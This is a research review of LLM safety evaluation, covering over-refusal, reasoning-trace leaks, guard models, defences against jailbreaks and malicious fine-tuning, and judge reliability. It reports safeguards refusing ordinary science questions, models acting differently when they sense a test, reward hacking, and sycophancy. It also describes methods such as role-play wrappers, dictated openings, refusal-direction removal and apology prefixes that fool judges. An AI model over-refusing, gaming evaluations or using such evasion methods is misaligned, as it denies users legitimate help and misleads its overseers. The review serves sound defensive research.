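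Improving safety and reducing over-refusal at the same time seems to be unusual. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested more than 120 models in *aiXamine* and found that stronger safety training generally went with more over-refusal. One model scored 99.3 out of 100 for safety on harmful requests but refused one in three harmless ones.

Most of the developers' results compare a new model with an older one, so they don't measure how much the same model's behaviour changes when the same request takes a different form. To show that, a developer would have to publish results for plain and harder versions of the same requests, with the failure rate for each version and the share of requests that fail in at least one. OpenAI warns in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

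We also don't know how models behave when they notice a test. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the less restricted version of the model that Anthropic released on November 9 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In an automated audit of its behaviour, internal readings linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, as the forum writer cheema complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

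A harmful question asked on its own looks more like a benchmark item, and less like ordinary use, than the same request halfway through a long conversation. If models respond more carefully when a prompt looks like a test, their scores on plain questions will make them look safer than they are, which could distort comparisons between wordings.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before every answer, so even a direct question now leads to the step-by-step reasoning that users once had to prompt for. Harmful content can appear in this reasoning as well as in the answer. Users may be able to read the reasoning, and software may store it or pass it on.

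Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, scored the reasoning and the final answer separately for 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model received about 41,000 prompts from seven public sources. Two judge models rated both parts from 1 (no real concern) to 5 (severe) on 20 principles, such as physical harm and privacy. The researchers called a part unsafe if its worst rating was 4 or more, which gives four possible outcomes:

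| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe reasoning | Safe | "Escape" |
| Unsafe reasoning | "Leak" | Unsafe throughout |

In one leak, when asked about poisoning someone's food, a model considered doses and ways to avoid detection, then refused to help. In one escape, the request was for "recipes" that might exist in a video game. The model reasoned harmlessly about the game's setting, then gave instructions for real weapons.

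On average, the judges rated the reasoning as more harmful than the answer for all 15 models. The largest gap, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 0.028 points on the five-point scale. But each gap is averaged over 20 principles, which shrinks a difference on any one of them. If a prompt's reasoning scored 5 on one principle, its answer scored 1, and the other 19 ratings matched, the gap for that prompt would be 0.2 points. An average of 0.028 could therefore come from gaps of that size on one prompt in seven, or from tiny gaps on nearly all prompts.

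Counting seriously harmful text gives different results for some models. Li and colleagues report these counts for three small open models on two further sets of about 2,000 prompts. The second set came from sources they had kept out of the main test.

| Number unsafe | First set, reasoning | First set, answers | Second set, reasoning | Second set, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 551 | 587 | 336 | 425 |
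| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 354 | 360 | 598 | 632 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 237 | 212 | 322 | 314 |

In four of the six comparisons, the answers were unsafe more often than the reasoning. Escapes (safe reasoning, unsafe answer) must have outnumbered leaks (unsafe reasoning, safe answer) in those four, because a response that is unsafe throughout adds one to both the answer and reasoning counts. Checking only the answers would miss every leak, but for the two DeepSeek models it would find at least as many failures as checking only the reasoning.

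Safe reasoning doesn't guarantee a safe answer either. Li and colleagues also tried a defence that pushes the model's hidden state away from unsafe directions. On the first set, it cut MiMo's unsafe reasoning from 237 cases to 54, but reduced its unsafe answers only from 212 to 161. At least 107 of those 161 answers therefore followed reasoning that counted as safe.

The study has no results for the same models with their reasoning switched off, so it cannot show whether reasoning makes answers safer. It also did not test the older defences, some of which may not suit reasoning models. For example, SafeDecoding corrects only the first few tokens, which in a reasoning model would be the start of the reasoning, and a refusal there might not carry through to the answer.

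### Guard models on unfamiliar prompts

A guard model is a separate model that classifies a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. It too has to recognise harm in unfamiliar wording.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available guards in November 2025 on 1,300 prompts from public sets and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but got only 33.8% of the new ones right. Every guard with published results for both groups did worse on the new prompts.

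Part of this decline comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guard that let nearly everything through would do fairly well on the public prompts and terribly on the new ones, even if wording made no difference to it. The last two columns below show scores for the harmful prompts alone, calculated from Young's results. The scores are ranges because Young does not separately report how the guards did on the 10 harmless new prompts.

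| Guard model | All public prompts, % correct | All new prompts, % correct | Harmful public prompts caught, % | Harmful new prompts caught, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 84–85 | 37–44 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |

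The three guards that did best on public prompts did miss far more of the new ones. LlamaGuard caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either group, so its apparent loss of 26 points does not mean it missed more of the new ones. Young recommends Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as a guard that generalises well, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts, whether public or new.

Young suggests that some guards may have been trained on the public prompts, but accepts that the test cannot prove it. The new prompts were also harder, since many placed a harmful aim in a plausible business or research setting, whereas public prompts often stated theirs openly. On the 28 prompts with a business setting, the guards' average error rate was 97%. Testing the guards on new but openly harmful prompts would help separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of disguise.

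Young also tested five of the guards with seven versions of their instructions. Qwen3Guard's accuracy changed by only one point between versions, while that of Google's ShieldGemma-2B changed by 21. Young proposes that this kind of stability may be a sign that a guard will generalise. Qwen3Guard does not fit this idea, since it was the most stable of the five and lost the most accuracy on new prompts.

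Two guards also sometimes answered the request instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. In some cases, the guard wrote the harmful content it was supposed to block.

Safeguards in products can also block harmless requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its safeguards passed requests on certain topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes affect harmless requests. Outside testers triggered the safeguards much more often. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, and that its safeguards flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly all biology and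 cybersecurity questions.

All of these figures could be right, because benchmarks contain far more technical science than ordinary conversations do. They also make any score for Fable 5 harder to interpret. Vals AI published one set of results that included the weaker model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Only the first set reflects what a user would receive.

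## What makes protection carry over to new framings and altered models?

Some remedies for these failures aim for the same answer however a user words the request. Others restore the weights behind a model's refusals, or add a check for harm that still works after the weights have changed. Researchers have usually tested each remedy against new framings or against altered weights, but not both. Jiang and Pan (2025) tested both in *MetaDefense*, using disguised requests on fine-tuned models, and their defence kept harmful answers to about 11% or less. They did not test it on requests for programs or on models edited with a method like ROME.

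### The same answer to every wording

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a reworded request as it already responds to the plain one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied it to harmful requests from HarmBench. They wrapped each request in extra text, such as a role-play scenario or a long list of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs of plain and wrapped requests in which the model refused the plain one but answered the wrapped one, leaving 830 to 1,330 pairs, depending on the model.

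The model's own refusal of the plain request, y, then becomes the target for the wrapped one. Training minimises

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | wrapped request, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the refusal's t-th token. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely after the wrapped request. Nobody has to write the refusals by hand, and if a developer changes what the model should refuse, the new model can supply new targets.

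Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, gave harmful answers to 67.8% of the wrapped requests in one test set before training and 2.9% afterwards. Training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Averaged over two test sets of each kind, the trained model answered 5.7% of harmful requests and only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would fix this, but they did not add any.

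They also tried matching the model's internal states on the two prompts instead of its words. That version answered 88.3% of the harmless requests but also 38.1% of the harmful ones. These rates give a d' of about 2.3 for matching words and 1.5 for matching internal states, so matching words separated harmful from harmless requests better, as well as refusing more.

The 2.9% covers both kinds of wrapping that the model had seen in training and kinds it had not. If half of the test requests used unseen kinds, the rate on those could be anywhere from zero to 5.8%. Even 5.8% would be a large improvement, but the rate on unseen kinds could be much higher if they made up a smaller share of the test.

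### Learning from the model's own mistakes

The 2025 method trains on fixed refusals, so the model never gets feedback on what it would actually have written. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed this. Their model, the "student", writes its own answer to the wrapped request at every step of training. A frozen copy of the original model, the "teacher", sees the plain request and scores the student's answer token by token:

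δₜ = log p_student(yₜ | wrapped request, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p_teacher(yₜ | plain request, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the student gives "Sure" a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 1%, δ is about 4.1, and training lowers the student's probability for that word. If both give "Sorry" the same probability, δ is zero.

Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests, each with a role-play or scenario version, and tested them on 100 others. Training with either method cut the rate of harmful responses to ready-made jailbreaks from 32%–38% to 0%–4%. The researchers then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. Each attacker had eight sessions of up to five attempts at each request, and the attack on a request counted as successful if any attempt worked.

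| Model and training | Harmful answers under attack, % | Science questions right, % | Maths problems right, % | Instructions followed, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 95 | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, 2025 method | 16.9 | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, on-policy | 0 | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 100 | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, 2025 method | 12.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
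| Qwen3-8B, on-policy | 1.2 | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, none | 94 | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 2025 method | 0 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, on-policy | 0 | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

The on-policy version was safer than the 2025 method on both Qwen models, but the size of its lead is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The table uses the paper's detailed results, while the main text gives 12% and 4% for the 2025 method on those models, and the introduction gives the attacker's success rate as 87% of requests. On gpt-oss-20b the two methods tied at zero, but the 2025 method left the model hardly able to do anything else.

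"Minimal" understates the degradation in the on-policy results. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on science questions and 22 on maths, far more than chance would explain. All three models also got 8 to 16 points worse at following instructions.

The study does not cleanly test a kind of framing that was absent from training. Every ready-made jailbreak used role play or a scenario, as the training examples did. The attacking model could have produced a different kind of framing, but it started from examples of the same kind.

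A good test would be to train a model on role play alone and see whether it refuses TechHazardQA's requests for pseudocode. Researchers could also add pairs of plain and pseudocode requests to the training data, but only where the model handles the plain question safely. Undefended Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 43% of TechHazardQA's direct questions, so at most 57% of them could supply a good answer to copy, and Mistral would have fewer.

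The same limit matters for altered models. If an edit has weakened refusals of plain questions on some topic, consistency training could spread the harmful answers to other wordings. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* tested seven such methods on 108 models that had been fine-tuned to misbehave. Training generally reduced reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) but increased sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Using the unaltered model as the teacher might avoid the problem, since the on-policy method needs only a teacher that refuses plain requests properly.

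### Subtracting harm from the weights

Safety Arithmetic, the defence that Hazra and colleagues built for unedited, edited and fine-tuned models, changes the weights directly. It first subtracts a "harm vector", the difference in weights between a copy of the model fine-tuned on harmful answers and the original:

τ = θ_harmful − θ_original

Hazra and colleagues subtract only the largest 10% of its values from the model they want to repair:

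θ_repaired = θ_target − λτ′

Here τ′ is the trimmed vector, and λ, between 2 and 3, sets the strength of the subtraction. Trimming limits the side effects, because subtracting more of the vector lowered the model's MMLU score.

The second step acts while the model runs. The researchers took about 30 harmful questions and paired each with a harmful answer and a safe one. They recorded the hidden states for both answers and found the main direction in which those states differed. The defence adds a small multiple of that direction to the hidden state at every layer and token, then rescales the result to the hidden state's original length. This resembles SafeInfer's safety amplification, except that SafeInfer builds its vector from safe answers only and adds it at one layer.

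| Model | AdvBench, harmful answers, % | HEx-PHI, harmful answers, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, unedited | 19.81 → 6.15 | 42.42 → 11.82 |
| Llama-2, harmless edit | 25.19 → 5.96 | 43.64 → 6.97 |
| Llama-2, harmful edit | 21.92 → 6.15 | 45.45 → 7.27 |
| Mistral 7B, unedited | 60.96 → 24.23 | 54.55 → 35.15 |
| LlamaMath, fine-tuned for maths | 56.73 → 15.58 | 64.24 → 24.55 |
| WizardMath, fine-tuned for maths | 79.62 → 37.69 | 77.27 → 20.00 |
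| EvolCodeAlpaca, fine-tuned for code | 92.19 → 51.54 | 81.21 → 65.76 |

The method worked best on Llama-2, edited or not, and worst on the code model, which still gave harmful answers to most requests. Steering the hidden states alone only reduced the code model's rate of harmful answers on AdvBench from 92% to 88%, and it did not help WizardMath. These models may have too little tendency to refuse for steering to strengthen.

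The lower rates on Llama-2 did not come from refusing more harmless questions. On XSTest, refusals of these questions roughly halved to 8.7% on the unedited model and did not change on an edited one.

The NicheHazardQA results are poor evidence, though they look even better at 2% for the harmless edit, because Hazra and colleagues used that set's questions to build the harm vector. They tested Safety Arithmetic on several kinds of altered model, but only with plain prompts that asked just for an answer, so there are no results for instruction prompts.

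### The repair needs the original model

For an edited model, Hazra and colleagues confine the subtraction to the edited layer and the layers on either side of it. They find the edited layer by comparing every layer with the original model's. Someone who downloads an edited model can make this comparison only if they know which model it came from and can get the original weights.

Anyone with those weights could also remove the edit completely by copying the original layer back. The repair is therefore useful mainly to people who want to keep the new fact. But the tests of general ability covered only unedited and fine-tuned models, so they do not show whether an edited fact survives the subtraction.

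The subtraction also may not specifically undo the edit's effects. After the harmless edit, the defence lowered Llama-2's AdvBench rate by 19 points, to well below its level before the edit. Changing three layers may simply make Llama-2 refuse more harmful requests, edited or not. Applying the same three-layer subtraction to the unedited model would show whether this is the case.

A second alteration can undo much of the defence's benefit. Hazra and colleagues tried an attack that removes the direction controlling refusal in a model's internal states. On HarmBench, Llama-2 with Safety Arithmetic gave harmful answers to 8% of requests before this attack and 19% after it. Without the defence, the attacked model gave harmful answers to 26%.

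### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

Newer methods for fine-tuned models are designed to avoid changing the weights again. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) adds a side network, about 3% to 4% of the model's size, that uses the model's hidden states to classify requests as harmful or not. Requests classified as harmful get a standard refusal, and the fine-tuned model answers the rest as usual.

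A side network trained for one fine-tuned model may not suit another, so a second network, the hypernetwork, produces one for each model. The method runs a few sample prompts through the fine-tuned model and averages its hidden states at each layer. The hypernetwork turns those averages into the side network's weights in a single pass, with no further training. Aliev and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on models they had fine-tuned on 18 datasets and side networks they had trained for each one. They then tested it on models fine-tuned on four other datasets, and repeated this with three different choices of the four.

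On new versions of Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B, HyperSafe cut harmful-response rates from between 19% and 31% to below 1%, while accuracy on the models' own tasks stayed within 1% on average. Unlike Safety Arithmetic on an edited model, HyperSafe does not need the original weights once the hypernetwork exists. However, building the hypernetwork for a family of models first requires fine-tuning many copies.

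There is much less evidence that the protection carries over to new framings. The harmful requests used for testing came from BeaverTails, AdvBench and HEx-PHI, and the side networks had trained on other questions from BeaverTails. Task accuracy is also a weak check for over-refusal, since maths problems rarely resemble harmful requests. HyperSafe is in effect a guard model fitted to one chat model, and the guard models in Young's tests often missed harmful prompts whose aim was hidden in a plausible setting.

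Another approach adds the protection before anyone alters the model. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small teacher model whose developers had included safety material throughout pre-training. An ordinary student model writes its own answers, and the teacher corrects them token by token, much as in on-policy consistency training.

Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned the student on school maths problems. Its average harmful-response rate rose by 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 for a similar model that had received only ordinary safety training. This smaller rise did not depend on any repair after fine-tuning. The student also scored 48% on tests of general ability, while the teacher scored 27%.

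### Steering only when a detector fires

Unlike safety amplification, a gate steers the model only when a detector flags the request. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested a gate on several kinds of language model, including Falcon-Mamba, which passes information between words without attention heads.

Their detector is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states. They trained it on harmful and harmless requests, and wrapped some of each in jailbreaks so that it could not just learn to recognise the wrapping. If the detector flags a request, the software adds a "refusal direction" at selected layers for the whole answer.

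The gate cut Falcon-Mamba's harmful-response rate from 98% to 5% against a jailbreak that tells the model to begin its reply by agreeing. The researchers also tried an attack that adjusts its wording to get past the detector. The detector still flagged all 100 prompts, and the rate fell from 15% to 1%. But the same attack weakened the detector on a model with attention heads, so this robustness may not extend to most chat models.

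Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge that a fixed refusal worked just as well as the steering when the same detector triggered it, so the steering itself added no protection. The defence therefore carries over to new framings only if the detector still works on them. When the researchers left the hardest category of XSTest out of the detector's training, its AUC on that category was only 0.78, compared with almost perfect scores elsewhere.

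They assumed that an attacker could change the prompt but not the weights, so they report no results for the gate on edited models. In one experiment, they took a harm detector from Llama 3.1 and rotated it to fit Falcon-Mamba's internal states. When few labelled examples were available, it caught 11.4 percentage points more harmful prompts than a detector trained on Falcon-Mamba from those examples, at the same false-alarm rate. A detector that can be transferred between such different models might also keep working after a small edit to the weights, perhaps with some refitting.

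In tests on three models, *TERM* (2026), a newer defence that also acts while the model is running, had the best average results of eight methods against seven jailbreaks and the fewest refusals on two sets of harmless requests. The average can still hide one jailbreak that works well, which an attacker could choose to use.

### Safety instructions depend on what surrounds them

A safety instruction in the prompt can stop working when the rest of the prompt changes. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of safety instruction. A role prompt tells the model that it is a safe assistant, and a task prompt tells it to produce safe answers. They tested each with and without example dialogues, using six jailbreaks and four sets of requests on models including Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama.

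Adding examples raised the share of safe answers by 2.0% on average with role prompts but lowered it by 6.6% with task prompts. The largest loss was 21.2%. A developer who tested a task prompt alone and later added examples to improve the model's style could weaken the defence without changing the safety instruction.

Wang and colleagues argue that examples reinforce a role but draw attention away from a task. In their analysis, the attention left for the instruction shrinks roughly in line with

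instruction length ÷ (instruction length + length of examples)

An instruction of 100 tokens followed by 400 tokens of examples would then keep about a fifth of the attention. But the examples also dilute a role prompt, so dilution alone cannot explain why the effects go in opposite directions. The explanation depends on the reinforcement outweighing the dilution, which the formula does not show.

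These tests varied the prompt but not the models' weights. SafeInfer's safety vector also comes from prompts with examples, but nobody has reported how SafeInfer behaves when a user's prompt contains its own examples.

### New disguises on altered models

Jiang and Pan's test comes closest to combining the two problems. In their scenario, a company trains a model to be safe using only direct harmful requests, then lets a customer fine-tune it on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The customer then sends harmful requests to the fine-tuned model. In three of the four conditions, the customer disguises these requests in a way that the company's safety training did not include.

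MetaDefense trains the model to judge harm as a separate task. Before answering, the software asks the model whether the request is harmful and compares the probabilities of "harmful" and "harmless". If "harmless" wins, the model writes

k = 32 × p("harmless")

tokens, or thereabouts, before the software asks the same question about the answer so far. The less certain the model is that a request is harmless, the sooner the next check comes. The software stops the answer as soon as "harmful" wins.

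The table shows harmful-response rates for Llama-2 7B, averaged over three fine-tuning tasks. This was the pretrained version, so all of its safety training came from the experiment.

| Defence | Direct, % | Dictated opening, % | Role play, % | Ban on refusal wording, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 78.8 | 82.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary safety training | 38.8 | 78.2 | 58.9 | 60.2 |
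| Booster | 3.5 | 63.6 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| Booster with Llama Guard | 2.6 | 22.2 | 27.3 | 29.5 |
| Separate classifier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| MetaDefense | 1.0 | 1.7 | 7.2 | 4.1 |

Booster, which trains a model to resist harmful fine-tuning, did very well on direct requests but failed on at least half of the disguised ones. MetaDefense's failure rate stayed below 8% throughout. On two smaller chat models, its highest failure rates were 9.1% and 11.1%.

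A separate classifier, built from a second copy of the model, did even better than MetaDefense on Llama-2, but MetaDefense needs half as much memory. Both worked, which suggests that the important step is judging harm separately from writing the answer. This would make sense if models often recognise harm without refusing. Most of MetaDefense's protection came from checking the request. With only the checks during the answer, its rates were between 10% and 33%.

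The experiment cannot separate the effect of the disguise from that of fine-tuning. The customer's harmful training examples used the same disguise as the test requests, so fine-tuning had trained the model to comply with it. Booster's jump from 3.5% to 63.6% therefore reflects different fine-tuning as well as a different prompt. Testing the same disguises before fine-tuning would show how much each contributed.

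The over-refusal figures are not very informative either. MetaDefense wrongly flagged at most 1.4% of harmless requests, but these were film reviews, news articles and school maths problems. A harmless question about killing a Python process would be a harder test. The defence also relies on the company's software to run the checks, so anyone who downloaded the weights could skip the checks.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) offers a different reason to think that one defence could protect against both new framings and altered models. Its method, PATCHER, trains models to withstand simulated attacks on their weights. These models also resisted three prompt-based jailbreaks better than models with other defences against harmful fine-tuning. The paper reports separate experiments for the two kinds of attack, so it does not show what happens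 when an attacker uses both.

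## How should a defence be tested before its score is trusted?

To test new framings and altered weights together, researchers would put each harmful question to the model in all three prompt forms, before and after an edit, with and without the defence. They would do the same with a matching harmless question on each topic. With 500 questions of each kind, that comes to 12,000 answers for one model and one edit.

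The test should use the same questions in every setting, because otherwise a difference in scores between two settings might only mean that one set of questions was harder. Zhou and colleagues used the same questions across different wordings, but their harmless requests did not match the harmful ones in topic. Banerjee and colleagues do not say whether they used the same TechHazardQA questions in every setting.

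### Questions the defence has not seen

Test questions should play no part in building a defence, but Banerjee and colleagues fitted both parts of SafeInfer on HarmEval and then also tested it on HarmEval. The rates for the 11 topics, with and without SafeInfer, are all multiples of 2%, which fits 50 questions per topic, or 550 in total. That is about the size of the whole set, so the test almost certainly included questions they had used for fitting. For the vector alone, they used about 100 prompts with 11 questions each, enough to include every HarmEval question twice.

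Despite this overlap, SafeInfer's results on HarmEval depended on the model. On Llama-2, it removed 95% of harmful answers to HarmEval's direct questions, about the same as on NicheHazardQA (94%) and HEx-PHI (93%). On Mistral, it removed only 17%, its worst result on any of the six sets.

The jailbreak tests in Banerjee's thesis are more suspicious. The table averages the results for five jailbreak methods on Llama-2.

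| Harmful-response rate under jailbreaks, % | AdvBench | HarmEval |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 38 | 53 |
| SafeDecoding | 9 | 15 |
| SafeInfer | 3 | 1 |

The jailbreaks worked better on HarmEval than on AdvBench against the undefended model and SafeDecoding, but less well against SafeInfer. We would expect this pattern if SafeInfer had an advantage on questions it was built from. AdvBench is the fairer comparison, and SafeInfer still leads there.

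Choosing a defence's settings on the test data causes a milder version of the same problem. Banerjee and colleagues don't mention using a separate set of questions to choose the strength of the safety vector. If they chose it using XSTest, SafeInfer's 20% refusal rate on that test is the best of several tries.

Splitting a question set at random does not prevent leakage when the set contains near-repeats. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among AdvBench's 520 prompts. A random split would put some of these in both the training and test sets. It is safer to hold out whole topics for testing. It is also safer to hold out one prompt form, because if a defence is fitted on every form, the test cannot show whether its protection carries over to a new one.

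### Does the judge count empty answers?

A model can fail to refuse a harmful question and still give a useless answer. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for jailbreaking GPT-4 by translating harmful questions into Scots Gaelic, but most of the answers they got were vacuous or incoherent. They also found that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable.

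Requests for programs could have the same effect. One sample answer in the TechHazardQA paper by Banerjee and colleagues is a function that calls other functions, such as one to write a message and one to send it, without defining any of them. When asked about ethical concerns, GPT-4 might label a skeleton like this harmful because of its function names alone. With SafeInfer running on the unedited Llama-2, GPT-4 labelled as harmful 43 of 700 answers to direct questions and 116 of 700 answers to instruction prompts. If 73 of those 116 were skeletons, they would account for the whole difference, but nobody has published a count.

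Souly and colleagues' own judge scores how useful an answer is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is rated 0 or 1, and "specific" and "convincing" are each rated from 0 to 1. A program skeleton rated 0 for "specific" and 0.25 for "convincing" would score 0.125, but a yes-or-no judge might count it as a full success.

To compare the judges, five paid raters scored 1,361 responses that four models gave to prompts using 17 jailbreaks. The "average error" column shows how far each judge's scores were above or below the human scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

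| What the judge looks for | Average error | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of stock refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Breach of ethical, legal or safety guidelines | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| Content flagged by OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| The specific harmful behaviour (HarmBench's classifier) | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| Specific and convincing help (StrongREJECT) | +0.01 | 0.85 |

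The judge that looked for breaches of guidelines is the most similar to SafeInfer's. It rated answers as more harmful than people did and was a poor guide to which jailbreaks worked best. The comparison favours StrongREJECT, because Souly and colleagues asked people to rate roughly what their own judge was designed to measure. But HarmBench's classifier, which another team built, did almost as well.

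The moderation service erred in the other direction, which adds to the doubt about the zeros that Saglam and Kalogerias reported.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the same human-labelled answers. Five used the same underlying language model, so that differences between them would come from their methods. The sixth, HarmBench's classifier, is its own model. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, performed best, followed by StrongREJECT.

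One of Mu's two datasets has 330 answers, none of which are outright refusals. People labelled 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. The counts below are calculated from Mu's percentages.

| Judge | Answers labelled successful | Wrongly labelled successful | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 77 | 10 | 6 |
| JailbreakBench's judge, one overall verdict | 85 | 30 | 18 |

JailbreakBench's judge puts the success rate at 26%, close to the human figure of 22%, but only because many of its false positives and false negatives cancel out. More than a third of the answers it labelled successful were false positives. These inflate the measured success rate most when real successes are rare, as they should be with a good defence. If only 5% of such answers were harmful, a judge with the same error rates would report about 15%.

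Mu concludes that adding structure to a judge can improve it. However, JailbreakRadar's judge applies three criteria and still did much worse than JADES. One of those criteria can be met by willingness to help alone, so the choice of criteria probably matters as much as their number. Each dataset came from a team that had built one of the judges, although JADES did better on both.

### Agreement with people

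SafeInfer's judge agreed with people on more than 93% of responses, but when most responses are safe, a high agreement rate can hide disagreement about the harmful ones. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o recheck 250 labels from their main judge, Claude. The two agreed on 95.2% of the labels, but of the 26 responses that at least one judge labelled harmful, they agreed on only 14. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67.

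SafeInfer's rate on direct questions is about 6%, so a disagreement rate of up to 7% could be as large as the rate itself. The 93% agreement figure also combines all prompt forms, which could hide a judge that is accurate on prose but poor on programs. Zhou and colleagues report their judge's agreement with a person by language, with a kappa of 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for the mixture. A test of instruction prompts needs a similar breakdown by prompt form. It should also include the question the human labellers answered, because people who look for ethical concerns will agree with a judge that does the same.

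### Judges that trust an apology

Guard models cost less to run as judges than large general models, but a refusal phrase can mislead them. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) took responses that people had labelled harmful and added each of three stock refusal sentences to the start in turn. For 38% of the responses, at least one of these sentences made the guard model WildGuard-7B change its label from harmful to safe. Three control sentences did so for less than 1%. WildGuard had caught only 67% of the harmful responses without any added sentence, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its correct labels.

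The average across seven guards was 16%. Two other guards, trained on data with more varied safe answers, did only slightly worse with refusal sentences than with the controls. The training data probably explains the problem. In WildGuard's data, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "safe", so the model could learn that an apology means the response is safe.

This error would favour a defence that adds apologies. SafeDecoding corrects only the opening of a response, so a response that apologised and then complied might pass as safe. Feng and colleagues did not test GPT-4, and they added the sentences themselves, so it is unclear how often this would affect real scores.

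Researchers can check a judge for both kinds of error by planting test cases among the responses it scores. Some would be empty programs with alarming names, and others would be harmful answers that open with an apology. A judge that gets many of either kind wrong is unsuitable for comparing prompt forms.

### Did the new wording keep the request?

Rewording can also remove the harm from a request, which makes the model look safer than it is. This happened most often with Zhou and colleagues' indirect versions, where about 65 of the 370 had lost their original intent.

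That is enough to affect the results. DeepSeek-V3 gave 70 harmful answers to the standard wording and 25 to the indirect wording, a fall of 45. The versions that lost their intent could explain the entire fall in the extreme case, but only about 12 of the 45 if they were spread evenly over the requests.

Zhou and colleagues also recalculated the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one wording, leaving out rewordings that no longer had the original intent. The share fell from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not change for GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3, so their main finding still holds with this check. But the same model judged both intent and harm, so a weakness in that model could affect both judgments.

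A person should compare each version of a question with the original and, if one version fails, drop the question from every setting to keep the comparison fair. Banerjee and colleagues report no such check for instruction prompts, which badly need one because some of their questions make little sense as programming tasks.

### Figures that disagree

Two undefended rates for the unedited Llama-2 differ between tables in the SafeInfer paper. For direct questions from HarmEval, the rate is 21.63% in the main table and 12.73% in the table on edited models. For instruction prompts, it is 86.85% in the main table and 86.15% in the other. Banerjee's thesis repeats all four figures without explaining the differences.

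The topic results average to 21.63% and 86.85%, which supports those figures. The discrepancy hardly matters, but 86.15% is probably a typing error, because it differs from 86.85% by one digit and no whole number of answers out of 700 gives it exactly.

The difference between the two HarmEval figures for unedited Llama-2 matters because the edited model's rate, 18.18%, falls between them. Depending on which figure is right, the edit made Llama-2 either safer or more dangerous on this set. Both figures match whole numbers of answers out of 550 (119 and 70), so the lower one may come from a second run or a different set of labels.

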